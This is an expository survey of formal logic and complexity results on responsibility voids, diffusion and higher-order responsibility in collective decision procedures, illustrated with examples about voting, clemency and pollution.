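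A simplified United States Senate has two senators, who vote by paper ballot, and a Vice President who breaks ties. In a tie, the Vice President can force either outcome and is therefore responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao call such an agent a *dictator* at that point. If the senators agree, the Vice President never votes. Both unanimous outcomes are voids, because neither senator could have forced the opposite result by switching sides, which would only have produced a tie.

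In another example, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by secret majority vote. No committee member is responsible, since none can force a result alone. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chose, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path contains a point at which one agent could force either outcome. This agent can differ between paths. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with perfect information and two possible outcomes has no voids exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

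If an agent is a dictator somewhere on the path, that agent could have forced the opposite outcome and is therefore responsible for the one that occurred.

For the other direction, suppose that some path has no dictator. We can then find a void, possibly at the end of a different path:

1. If nobody could force either outcome at any point before the path ended, its ending is a void.
2. Otherwise, go to the first point at which some agent *a* can force an outcome, say No. Agent *a* cannot also force Yes, or it would be a dictator. Nobody else can force Yes either, because *a* could stop them by forcing No.
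3. Let *a* take an action that preserves its power to force No. This action may lead to several branches, depending on what the others do. On at least one of them *a* still cannot force Yes, since otherwise it could already have forced Yes by taking this action. Follow that branch.
4. Repeat step 3 until the path ends. The ending is No, because *a* never lost the power to force No. Nobody on the path could ever have forced Yes, so the ending is a void.

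In the missile example, the President can force No at the start by withholding the order, but cannot force Yes. Step 3 follows the branch where the President withholds the order, and ends at the first void in the table.

The theorem does not extend to three outcomes. Suppose one manager strikes a name off a list of three job candidates and a second manager hires one of the remaining two. Whoever is hired, the second manager could have hired the other remaining candidate, so someone is always responsible. But neither manager can ever choose freely among all three, so neither is a dictator. Naumov and Tao give a three-outcome counterexample of the same kind.

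### Avoiding diffusion as well

A designer may also want to avoid diffusion, since agents who are all responsible can blame one another. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which agents take turns and see all earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, in which the agents' moves select one agent to decide the outcome alone. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

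Together, the two theorems imply that a turn-taking procedure with two outcomes and no diffusion has no voids. The converse is false. Suppose Congress, treated as one agent, passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Congress and the President are both responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. But the procedure has no voids, because Congress can force either outcome from the beginning.

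Naumov and Tao mention majority voting by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. This works, but with three or more voters it works only because no voter can ever force a result, so every result is a void, meaning that nobody is responsible for it.

### When an agent could win but does not know how

In 2017, candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after a tied vote. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. One of the straws would win him the seat, so if we ignore what he knows, he can force either result and is responsible if he loses.

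Naumov and Tao, like Gladyshev and colleagues, instead require the agent to know how to force the opposite outcome. They also count an agent as knowing how if every action available to it leads to a position where it will know how. This rule covers procedures that make people set aside what they know, such as when a judge tells a jury to ignore some evidence. Under these definitions, every result of drawing straws is a void.

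Hidden information splits the idea of an elected dictatorship in two:

- In an elected *epistemic* dictatorship, every path has a point at which one agent knows how to force either outcome.
- In an elected *semi-epistemic* dictatorship, every path has a point at which one agent knows how to force one outcome and has some way to force the other, perhaps without knowing what it is.

Every procedure of the first kind is void-free, and every void-free procedure is of the second kind, but the reverse is not true in either case.

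A small change to the straws example shows that the second condition is too weak. Suppose Bob can also concede the seat to Alice. He now knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator. But if he concedes, the result is a void, because nobody knew how to make him win.

The first condition is stronger than necessary, as an office procedure modelled on Naumov and Tao's counterexample illustrates. Alice sends an application to Bob or to Carol. If Carol receives it, she either approves it, or rejects it and forwards it to Bob. Bob cannot tell a rejected file from one that came directly from Alice. He can stamp the file "approved", keep it for his own final decision, or send it to Carol for hers, but his choice affects the outcome only if the file came directly from Alice.

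Suppose it did, and Bob stamps it. He is responsible for the approval, because he knew that keeping the file would let him ensure a rejection. But he did not know how to ensure an approval, because Carol might already have rejected the application. Nobody on this path knew how to ensure both outcomes. Every other path includes a free decision by Bob or Carol, so the procedure has no voids.

### Definitions that do not require a guarantee

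Earlier work on voids used weaker definitions of responsibility, under which ordinary committees do better.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold an agent responsible if it contributed causally to an outcome and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. An action contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of actual actions that together were enough to produce the outcome. If three people vote unanimously for a harmful proposal and any two votes were enough to pass it, each vote contributed because it was a necessary part of a pair. Voting against would not have contributed, so all three voters are responsible under this definition, although none is under the ability-based one.

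Braham and van Hees apply this test to each feature of an outcome separately. Suppose a hiring committee has a three-way tie between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair picks Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. They call this *fragmentation*, and prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator.

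Naumov and Tao describe this as a result about one special kind of committee vote, but Braham and van Hees prove it for any game in which each player chooses a strategy and there are at least three possible outcomes. Braham and van Hees also draw a less gloomy conclusion: institutions should usually accept fragmentation to exclude voids, even though people may then dispute how much each feature matters, and so who deserves more blame.

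The special kind of vote is the *discursive dilemma*. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) quotes a version from *Responsibility Voids* (Braham and van Hees 2011) in which a committee of three decides whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue and therefore opposes the cut, but every issue passes two to one, so the cut goes ahead. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible for the result.

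In 2011, Braham and van Hees replied that each member could have made the cut less likely by voting no on all three issues. A void arises only if members have a duty to vote sincerely on each issue. They also described voids that arise when everyone has a justified but false belief about what the others will do, and they considered both kinds unimportant for committees. In 2018, they conceded that this view was not very convincing outside committees. For example, two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place and guess differently are not responsible for missing each other, because neither guess was better.

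*The Problem of No Hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2022) applies a best-effort standard without probabilities, under which a voter is responsible for a decision if a different vote would never have been worse at avoiding it and would sometimes have been better. Naumov and Tao note that this work completely characterises the void-free procedures among those in which a group votes on criteria and a fixed rule turns the results into a decision. Dictators do not appear in the characterisation.

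On this definition, the pay-cut procedure has no void, because voting no on everything is always the best way to avoid the cut. Voids can arise when the same answer sometimes counts for a decision and sometimes against it. Suppose a committee of three votes on whether a farming policy will produce a food surplus and whether the country needs one, and adopts the policy only if the two majority answers match. All three members answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the committee rejects the policy. Nobody is responsible, because the effect of each member's vote depends on how the others vote, and so no other vote would have been a safer way to avoid rejection.

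### Which outcomes need a responsible agent?

Naumov and Tao's theorem concerns procedures that are void-free on both sides, meaning that someone is responsible whether the answer is Yes or No. They conclude that anyone who wants such a procedure without dictators needs a form of responsibility other than the ability-based one. Many designers care about only one of the two answers, and the theorem does not show that ordinary shared decisions must have a void for that answer.

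*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the one-sided condition. A formula specifies which combinations of actions are permissible, and someone must be responsible only if the agents violate it. The agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier agents did. Such procedures are a special case of Naumov and Tao's trees, so the more hopeful result comes from the one-sided condition, not from a different kind of procedure.

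The two-person rule passes the one-sided test if the forbidden outcome is a launch, since any of the three people could have prevented it, but fails if the forbidden outcome is a failure to retaliate. This is consistent with the proof of the theorem, which constructs a void ending in the outcome that *a* had the power to force. When *a* has a veto over something harmful, the void ends in the harmless outcome, for which nobody needs to answer. More generally, giving anyone a veto over an outcome from the start removes every void for that outcome.

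Jiang and Naumov write that procedures without voids, without diffusion, or without either "exist in abundance". Their proofs support this in the sense that such procedures can encode arbitrarily complicated logical formulas. They did not survey real institutions, so we cannot infer from their result how many institutions avoid voids, diffusion, or both.

The one-sided condition is also not always enough. A clemency procedure can err by keeping a deserving prisoner in prison or by releasing a dangerous one, and courts and hiring committees can err in two similar ways. If either answer may be wrong, the designer needs someone to be responsible for both, and the theorem applies in full.

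An elected dictatorship can be less oppressive than its name suggests. In a hypothetical procedure from Naumov and Tao, a colonial Assembly sends a bill to the Governor or the King. The Governor can return it to the Assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the King, whose decision is final. Nobody controls the result from the start, but each path ends with one body that is free to approve or reject the bill and is solely responsible for the result.

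### Changing the order of moves

A designer can sometimes remove a void by having agents act in turn. In Jiang and Naumov's example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition, each with a red, a white and a blue costume. A woman and a man from each team must appear in the same colour. The three forget to coordinate, and the judges disqualify them because Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue. This is a void because none of them alone could have guaranteed a match.

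If they choose in turn and see the earlier choices, the result depends on the order.

| Order | Responsible for a disqualification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | nobody | void |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | one responsible agent |

Ann can always match one of the men if she goes last, while neither man can guarantee a match before she chooses. If she goes first, each man can match her.

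The order Ann, Bob, Charles also shows how the two conditions differ. It has no void for disqualification. But if Bob matches Ann, the team qualifies whatever Charles does. Nobody had the power to make it fail, so no individual is responsible for the success. If Ann goes last, she can always choose whether to match, so there is no void for either outcome.

Making agents take turns cannot remove diffusion that already exists when they all act at once, because an agent that could prevent the outcome without knowing the others' choices can still do so. Taking turns does not always remove a void either. The clemency procedure has one whichever body goes first. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives another example, in which three factories each choose a lake to pollute. Choosing simultaneously is probably the worst arrangement for individual responsibility, but there is still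 a void when the factories choose one after another.

### Holding the group responsible

Sometimes removing a responsibility void would defeat the purpose of the design. Letting the President launch missiles alone would make someone responsible for a failure to retaliate, but it would also remove the safeguard against an unwanted launch. The alternative is to hold a coalition responsible instead of an individual. If the President gives the order and the missiles do not launch, the two officers are jointly responsible, because together they could have launched them.

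Braham and van Hees don't consider group responsibility because they want to test how far individual responsibility can go. They acknowledge that voids may disappear once groups can be responsible, since all the players of a coordination game can together bring about any outcome. On this view, their theorem shows the limits of holding only individuals responsible.

However, holding a group responsible can be unfair to some of its members. If one officer turned the key and the other did not, the first should not be blamed. As in the poisoned canteen example, evidence of who did what solves this problem. Given a record of who turned a key, only the second officer is responsible. If neither turned a key, only the pair is responsible, which seems right since one key would not have been enough.

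There is also a practical reason to prefer individual responsibility. Braham and van Hees argue that a procedure without voids gives decision-makers a reason to prevent serious harm from happening again, and that voids could let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Holding a group responsible provides a similar incentive only if its members expect to bear some of the consequences.

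A third option keeps responsibility individual but extends it to the void itself. When Montana's Board denies a petition, no individual is responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison. But the Board could have prevented this void by recommending release, because then either the prisoner would have gone free or the Governor would have been responsible for refusing. So the Board is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility and proves that repeating the step enough times closes every void in a turn-taking game. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) shows that when at most *d* agents act in sequence, there are no voids of order *d*. A procedure with two bodies therefore needs only the second order, but the guarantee for one with twenty may require the twentieth, and it is hard to see how an official could answer for a failure so far removed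 from the original harm.

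## How hard it is to verify that a design has no voids

Finding the void in the clemency procedure takes a minute, but forty officials who each make one yes-or-no decision can produce about a trillion combinations. Rulebooks usually state a condition that the result must meet rather than list every combination. Jiang and Naumov therefore study how hard it is to detect voids and diffusion when the rules are written as a formula.

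Their procedures have n agents, who each act once in a fixed order and know what the earlier agents did. Agent i acts by setting each variable in a block v_i to true or false. A choice between three costumes, for example, takes two variables, with two of the four settings standing for the same costume. A Boolean formula γ is true for the permitted combinations of actions and false for the others. In the clemency procedure with a deserving prisoner, let b mean that the Board recommends release and g that the Governor grants it. Then γ is b ∧ g.

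### Writing the check as a formula

Write ∃v for "there is a setting of v" and ∀v for "for every setting of v". Agent i could have secured a permitted result if this formula is true:

cf_i = ∃v_i ∀v_{i+1} … ∀v_n γ

The formula cf_i means that agent i has an action that makes γ true whatever the later agents do. The earlier agents' switches have no quantifier, so they keep the values those agents actually chose. Agent i is responsible for a violation exactly when γ is false and cf_i is true.

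The two properties that a designer wants are then:

- **No diffusion:** for all v_1, …, v_n, if cf_i and cf_j are true for two different agents, then γ is true.
- **No void:** for all v_1, …, v_n, if γ is false, then cf_i is true for at least one agent.

For the Board, the formula is ∃b ∀g (b ∧ g), which is false because the Governor may refuse. For the Governor, it is ∃g (b ∧ g), which is true exactly when the Board has recommended release. The procedure therefore has no diffusion for this outcome, but it has a void whenever the Board has not recommended release.

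The complexity of each property depends on what it takes to prove that a procedure lacks it. To prove diffusion, we give a combination that violates γ, choose two agents and an action for each, and show that each action would have secured γ whatever the later agents did. This has the form "exists, then for all", so diffusion is a Σ2 question and its absence is a Π2 question.

To prove that a design has a void, we again present a combination that violates γ. We must then show that for every agent and every action it could have taken, the later agents had some reply that would still have violated γ. This has the form "exists, for all, exists", so whether a void exists is a Σ3 question, and its complement, whether the design has no voids, is a Π3 question.

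### Why the bounds cannot be improved

Jiang and Naumov prove that the two problems are complete for Π2 and Π3. For diffusion, they start from an arbitrary question of the form "for every x, is there a y that makes φ true?", where x and y may be whole blocks of switches. They turn it into a procedure with two agents. One agent sets x and an extra switch z1, then the other sets y and an extra switch z2. The permitted combinations are those that satisfy

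γ = (¬φ ∧ z1) ∨ z2

The second agent can always secure γ by turning z2 on. The first can secure it only by choosing an x for which no y makes φ true. If such an x exists and both agents leave their extra switches off, γ is false and both are responsible. If no such x exists, the first agent is never responsible, so diffusion is impossible. The table shows the construction for two small formulas.

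| φ | Is there a suitable y for every x? | Can the first agent secure γ? | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y are equal | yes, y can copy x | no, the second can copy x and leave z2 off | none |
| x and y are both on | no, not when x is off | yes, with x off and z1 on | when z1 and z2 are both off |

The construction for voids starts from a question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that φ is true for every z?" and uses three agents. The first sets x, the second sets y and an extra switch t, and the third sets z. This time γ = φ ∧ t.

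Let φ be "at least one of x, y and z is on". The second agent can secure γ by turning on y and t, so it is responsible for every violation and there is no void.

Now let φ be "x is on, or y and z are equal". If x is off, no choice of y makes φ true for every z. Suppose the first agent leaves x off and the second leaves t off, which violates γ. The first agent could not have secured γ because it does not control t. The second could not have secured it either, because the third might have set z to the opposite of y. The third could not have secured it because t was already off by its turn, so no agent is responsible.

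The extra switch is essential. If γ were simply φ, the third agent could always have set z equal to y, so it would be responsible for the violation even though the answer to the original question is no.

Because two or three agents are enough for these proofs, the difficulty must come from the number of actions available to each agent. If every agent has only a short list of actions, a checker can write out the alternatives instead of quantifying over them. Checking that there are no voids then needs only "for all" quantifiers, so the problem is in coNP, though it can still be coNP-hard. In the reduction that shows this, a separate agent controls each variable of a formula φ, a last agent controls t, and γ is again φ ∧ t. This procedure has no voids exactly when φ is true for every setting of its variables.

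### Why asking for both properties is easier

A designer may want exactly one responsible agent for every violation. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this requirement is only Π2-complete, although it combines a Π3-complete condition with a Π2 condition, which would normally give a Π3-complete problem.

The proof uses *responsibility-free* procedures, in which no agent is responsible under any combination of actions. A procedure is responsibility-free exactly when γ is true for all combinations or false for all of them. Otherwise, the result is still open at the start, and we can follow actions that keep it open until we reach an agent whose every action settles it. At least one of these actions must lead to a permitted result and at least one to a violation, so the agent is responsible if it picks a violation. We can therefore check whether a procedure is responsibility-free by comparing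 γ across all pairs of combinations, which is a coNP problem.

We can now test for exactly one responsible agent by going through the agents in order:

1. If the next agent can secure γ, it will be responsible for any violation from here on. Nobody else may be responsible, so what remains after each of its actions must be responsibility-free.
2. If the next agent cannot secure γ, it will not be responsible. What remains after each of its actions must pass this same test.
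3. If no agents remain, γ must be true.

If each of the agent's actions settles the result, an action that leads to a permitted result for *some* later choices does so for *all* of them. Step 1 therefore needs only an "exists" condition, rather than "exists, then for all", which does not fit into Π2. Step 2 uses the negation of "exists, then for all", which already has the Π2 form.

In the salsa competition, the order Bob, Charles, Ann passes this test. Only Ann can guarantee a match, and her choice settles the result. The order Ann, Bob, Charles fails at step 1, because Charles can still save the team after Bob picks the wrong colour.

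The proof of hardness uses two agents and the requirement γ = φ ∧ z, where the first agent controls x and the second controls y and z. The first agent is never responsible, because it cannot turn z on. The second is responsible for every violation exactly when every x has a y that makes φ true. For example, there are no voids if φ means that x and y are equal, but if φ means that both are on, the first agent can create a void by leaving x off.

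### When the whole tree is available

Shi's polynomial-time test for voids takes the whole game tree as its input. For the ability-based definition, it works as follows:

1. For each agent, work back from the final outcomes and mark every position from which that agent can prevent the bad outcome.
2. Follow each path from the start and note which agents' marks appear on it.
3. Report a void wherever a path ends in the bad outcome without any marks.

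This is consistent with the Π3 result because the two results measure the size of the input differently. The tree for forty on/off decisions has about a trillion endings, while the formula for the same procedure may fit on one line. Time that is polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore be exponential in the length of the formula.

Shi also tests for voids under a combined definition, which counts an agent as responsible if it could have prevented the outcome or, in Shi's sense, saw to it. With two agents who can see each other's moves, an avoidable outcome never has a void under this definition. One of the agents made the move that removed the last alternative. Either that agent could force the outcome throughout, and so saw to it, or at some point it could not, and the other agent could then have prevented the outcome.

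A third agent can bring back the responsibility void, as the Montana case shows. In December 2014, while Barry Beach was petitioning for clemency, a bill in the state legislature proposed letting the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies the petition. The Board no longer counts as having seen to it that Beach stays in prison, because the Legislature could have let the Governor overrule it. Nobody could have guaranteed his release either, so nobody is responsible under the combined definition, although both the Legislature and the Board could have prevented this void. In reality, the state House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

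### Checking for higher-order voids

A designer may accept a void if someone is responsible for the void itself. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility*, factories A, B and C decide in turn whether to dump 20 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish.

| What happens | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C, for the dead fish | 1 |
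| A holds back and B dumps | B, for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fish | 2 |
| A dumps | A, for the fact that nobody is responsible at order 1 or 2 | 3 |

The first two orders leave a void whenever A dumps. If B and C have only 10 kilograms each, two orders are enough. B and C are then both responsible at order 1 if they dump and A does not, and A is responsible at order 2 whenever it dumps.

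Shi's general bound guarantees that a game tree with N endings has no voids at order N − 1. If twenty agents each set one switch, the tree has 1,048,576 endings, so the bound gives order 1,048,575. But order 20 is enough in this case, because each agent acts only once.

Deciding whether the first d orders leave no void is Π_{2d+1}-complete, where the subscript counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers. The Π_3 result is the case d = 1. Each further order adds two blocks, because an agent is responsible at that order if it could have acted so that no void of the previous order would arise, whatever the later agents did.

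The hardness proof extends the idea of the extra switch t. It uses 2d + 1 agents, one for each block of a formula that alternates between "for all" and "exists", and gives each even-numbered agent a switch that must be on. If the formula is false, the odd-numbered agents have a joint plan that guarantees a violation. If they follow this plan while all d extra switches are off, the violation has d + 1 separate reasons. Changing one agent's action can guarantee the removal of only one of these reasons, so no agent is responsible at order d or below.

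The printed proof has a small flaw here. It keeps the later agents' actions fixed when one agent changes its action. The odd-numbered agents may then no longer be following their plan, so the change can remove two reasons at once. The proof works if the odd-numbered agents respond to the change as their plan requires.

### Running the check with a solver

A designer could run these checks today with a quantified-Boolean solver, a program that decides whether a formula with "exists" and "for all" over on/off variables is true. This is a suggestion, since Jiang and Naumov report no implementation. The easiest method is to ask the solver for a void:

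1. Write γ and fix the order of the agents.
2. Introduce variables for a combination of actions that violates γ, with "exists" in front.
3. For each agent, introduce variables for an alternative action, with "for all" in front.
4. For each agent, introduce a separate copy of the later agents' variables, with "exists" in front, and require that these replies still violate γ.
5. Run the solver. If the formula is false, the procedure has no voids. If it is true, the values from step 2 describe one.

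For the clemency procedure, the solver would return a combination with b off. With twenty agents, the original actions, the alternatives and the replies need 230 blocks of variables, so the formula stays manageable despite the unmanageable number of combinations.

An ordinary SAT solver is enough if each agent has only a few actions. The salsa team has three dancers with three costumes each, so the formula has to encode only that each of nine alternatives could have failed. A single query then finds a void or shows there is none.

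Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on brute force, or on picking a design by luck and verifying that it works. This is too strong as practical advice, because their theorems concern the worst case and a committee's rules may be far simpler than the formulas in the proofs.

### Repairing a design

When a design fails, an algorithm can sometimes propose a better one. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* keeps the steps of a procedure fixed and changes who controls them. The goal is *k-oversight*, meaning that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so 1-oversight means that there are no voids. The input is an explicit graph, which may contain loops, and the algorithm takes polynomial time:

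1. Give level 0 to the harmful endings and to every position from which harm is inevitable.
2. Give level 1 to every remaining position with a step to level 0, and to every position whose steps all lead to positions that already have a level.
3. Continue in the same way with levels 2, 3 and so on until no new positions qualify.
4. If every starting position has level k or higher, or no level at all, let agent 1 control all positions at level 1, agent 2 those at level 2, and so on up to k. Otherwise, k-oversight is impossible.

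The method works because each step lowers the level by at most one, and every position above level 0 has a step that does not lower the level. Agent 2, for example, can always keep the level from falling from 2 to 1. Any path to harm passes through every level from k down to 1, so each of the k agents has a chance to stop it.

If the harm in the clemency procedure is that a deserving prisoner stays in prison, both decisions are at level 1, so the algorithm removes the void by giving both to one agent. This is the only division that works, but it abolishes the check that the Board was there to provide. The algorithm also cannot determine whether that agent is competent or legally allowed to make both decisions.

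The paper recommends 2-oversight for teams of AI agents as a defence against a single rogue agent. Jiang and Naumov would classify the same design as having diffusion, because two agents are responsible for every harm. The right view depends on whether the designer worries more about rogue agents or about agents blaming each other.

When agents act simultaneously, a designer can ban some actions instead of introducing an order. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, consider three factories that must each dump waste on one day of a three-day cycle. The fish die if all three choose the same day. Without a law, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so their death is a void. A law that prevents the death needs three bans, one for each day, but banning factory A from dumping on day 1 is enough to remove the void. If all three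 dump on day 1, A has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, B and C are responsible, because each could safely have used day 1.

Checking whether a given law leaves no void takes polynomial time if the input lists the forbidden combinations. Finding the smallest law that leaves no void is NP-hard. Shi and Naumov give an efficient algorithm that finds such a law with at most m times the minimum number of bans, where m is the number of agents. Assuming the unproved unique games conjecture, they also show that guaranteeing a factor noticeably below m − 1 is NP-hard.

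Much less checking is needed if the designer allows responsibility to be joint. With perfect information, every avoidable outcome has a responsible group, so one query testing whether γ is satisfiable is enough. But the group may be too large to be useful, and limiting its size makes the problem harder again. If groups are limited to two members, the check has up to five alternating blocks of quantifiers, because the second member can respond to what happens after the first one acts.

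Group responsibility and higher-order responsibility can also identify different agents. If factory A holds back while B and C both dump 20 kilograms, the responsible group is B and C, but only B is responsible at order 2. *Higher-Order Responsibility* counts having a single responsible agent as an advantage, because B and C cannot blame each other.

### What a pass certifies

A pass means that every violation of γ in the model has a responsible agent under the chosen definition, but that agent may not deserve any blame. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was injured when a lorry too heavy to stop hit him. In their model, a collision happens exactly when he brakes. The model passes both checks, and he is the only responsible agent. If we add the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, the lorry driver could also have prevented the collision,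 and the verdict changes to diffusion.

In their work on multi-step decisions, Shi and Naumov suggest representing chance events, such as the weather, as the choices of an extra agent called Nature. A checker that treats Nature like any other agent may pass a design in which only Nature is responsible for a disaster. The designer should therefore let Nature's choices affect the result but leave Nature out of the list of agents who can be responsible.

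Passing the check rules out voids only for outcomes that violate γ, so a designer who needs someone to be responsible whether or not γ holds has to run it again with ¬γ in place of γ.

Finally, a design that passes the check is free of voids only if the agents move in the order that was checked and each agent sees the earlier moves. For example, the salsa team's void returns if Ann dresses last but doesn't look at the men's costumes. Shi and Naumov found that when agents cannot see earlier moves, voids can remain at every order of responsibility, however high.

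## Whether the definitions agree on the same case

A design can pass the check for voids under one definition of responsibility and fail it under another. Two small cases from Jiang and Naumov show how this happens.

- **Pollution.** Factories A and B each decide whether to pollute a river. The fish die only if both pollute, and both do.
- **Clemency.** A state executes a prisoner unless its clemency board and its governor both support clemency. Neither does, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent.

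Here the board and the governor decide at the same time, unlike in Montana, and the two factories also decide at the same time. The two agents in each case are in the same position, so one entry covers both. An asterisk marks an entry that would change if the agents acted in turn or if the modeller filled in a detail differently.

| Definition | Each factory | Each official |
|---|---|---|
| Could have prevented the outcome, whatever the other did | yes | no |
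| Passively responsible: could have prevented it, given what the other did | yes | no* |
| Saw to the outcome | no* | yes* |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1) | 1 | 1/2* |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2* |
| Protocol-style verdict | {{A, B}}* | {{Board}, {Governor}}* |

### Where the entries come from

**Ability to prevent.** Either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, whatever the other did. The officials could have saved the prisoner only together, because clemency needed the support of both.

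*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses a version of **passive responsibility** that keeps the strategies of all the other agents fixed. If B pollutes, A can still save the fish by not polluting. If the governor refuses clemency, the board cannot save the prisoner. These answers match the ability-based ones only because, in both cases, the other agent acted in the way that made the fish or the prisoner hardest to save. If the board had supported clemency and the governor had refused, the governor would have been passively responsible, although he could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival on his own.

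**Seeing to it.** A's pollution does not guarantee that the fish die, because B might hold back. A single refusal does guarantee the execution, and the execution was not inevitable, because both officials might have supported clemency.

**Degree.** For a factory, k is 0, because the fish would have lived if that factory alone had acted differently. For an official, k is 1, because the other official has to change sides first.

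An agent's **Shapley share** is the probability that the coalition becomes able to prevent the outcome when that agent joins, if agents join in random order. The coalition gains this ability when the first agent joins in the pollution case, and when the second joins in the clemency case. Each of the two agents is equally likely to be first or second, so every share is 1/2.

Applying a protocol-based definition requires rules that agents can break. Suppose the rules forbid factories to pollute and require both officials to support clemency for an innocent prisoner. The factories are a joint cause of the fish dying, because pollution from one alone would not have killed them. Either official's refusal would have been enough to lead to the execution, so each official is an independent cause.

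Each factory's act was necessary but not sufficient for the harm, whereas each official's refusal was sufficient but not necessary. The ability-based, passive and degree entries depend on necessity, while seeing to it and the verdict depend on sufficiency. The Shapley value is the same in both cases because they are the same game with the good and bad outcomes swapped, which leaves the shares unchanged. Baier, Funke and Majumdar intend the values only for comparing players within one game, so the equal shares do not mean that a polluter and an official are equally responsible.

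### Entries that depend on the model

The passive entry for the officials assumes that neither would have reacted to the other. In the model used by De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent moves first and its environment responds. An investigator who knows only that both officials refused would therefore hold the board responsible, because the governor might have agreed if the board had. The same reasoning applies to the governor if we treat the board as his environment.

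Baier, Funke and Majumdar give an example in which the shares of causal responsibility depend on how one agent would have reacted to another's choice. Guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 does not fire it, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner with another gun. If guard 3 would have fired in any case, he bears all the causal responsibility. If he would not have fired had guard 1 left the gun unloaded, he and guard 1 bear half each.

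The order of moves also affects who sees to an outcome. If B decides after watching A pollute, B's choice determines whether the fish die, so B sees to their death at that moment by polluting. Under Shi's definition for procedures with several steps, neither factory sees to it, because neither could have forced the death from the start. In the clemency case, the first official to refuse determines the outcome, and the other's refusal doesn't change it.

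Some authors define seeing to it more strictly. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, counts an agent as actively responsible only if it guaranteed the outcome and could have guaranteed that it would not occur. No agent in either case meets both conditions. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that these conditions lead to "leniency on blameworthy agents", but adopts them because they greatly simplify the relation between active and passive responsibility.

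The officials' degrees of responsibility depend on how their decisions are handled. Suppose a clerk opens the board's letter first and, on finding a refusal, never opens the governor's. The case then has the same structure as Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's, so the board has degree 1 and the governor 0. The Shapley shares are also 1 and 0 if the board decides first and we use the optimistic reading from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, in which the states the run never visited would have helped.

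The verdict depends on what the rules allow. If A has a permit to pollute and B does not, A has followed the rules and the verdict is {{B}}. In the clemency case, suppose the prison has a separate procedure for double refusals, which a single refusal would not trigger. The stricter rule from Künnemann and colleagues keeps trusted parties on the branch they took, so under that rule the verdict becomes {{Board, Governor}}.

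The ability-based entries stay the same under all these changes, which helps an investigator who knows the rules but not how the agents would have reacted to one another.

### Rival accounts or different questions

Some authors treat the definitions as rivals, as Baier, Funke and Majumdar do in their dispute with Halpern and Pearl over Suzy and Billy. Ramírez Abarca starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. If that is a condition on all responsibility, it is a mistake to hold either official responsible.

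Others think "responsibility" has several meanings. De Giacomo and colleagues call it "polysemic" and distinguish making something happen from letting it happen. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that different fields may need different notions. In their example, a judge looking for a killer might require that a group be responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a physician looking for the virus that killed a patient might accept responsibility in just one such history. The example varies the standard of proof more than the definition, but it supports the point that the right test depends on how the investigator will use the answer.

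Shi and Naumov argue that a theory needs both ability-based responsibility and seeing to it, because neither is a special case of the other. An athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympics sees to it that she does not win a gold medal, but she could not have guaranteed winning one. They also prove that neither notion can be defined in terms of the other when agents take turns. This shows that the two carry different information, but not that both are kinds of responsibility, since a person's height and guilt cannot be defined in terms of each other either.

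The two notions are more closely related in games with one simultaneous move, where ability-based responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it. Naumov and Tao prove in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* that even in these games, seeing to it cannot be defined in terms of ability-based responsibility.

The groups that could have prevented an outcome are even more closely connected to the sets in a protocol-style verdict. Suppose that each agent has one harmful and one harmless option, that every agent chose the harmful one, and that additional harmful acts never prevent the harm. Each set in the verdict was enough to cause the harm on its own, so a group could have prevented the harm exactly when it contains at least one member of every set. The verdict on the pollution case has one set, {A, B}, so either factory could have prevented the harm. The verdict on the clemency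 case has two sets, one for each official, so preventing the harm required both of them. A checker can compute the preventing groups from the verdict's sets, or the sets from the groups.

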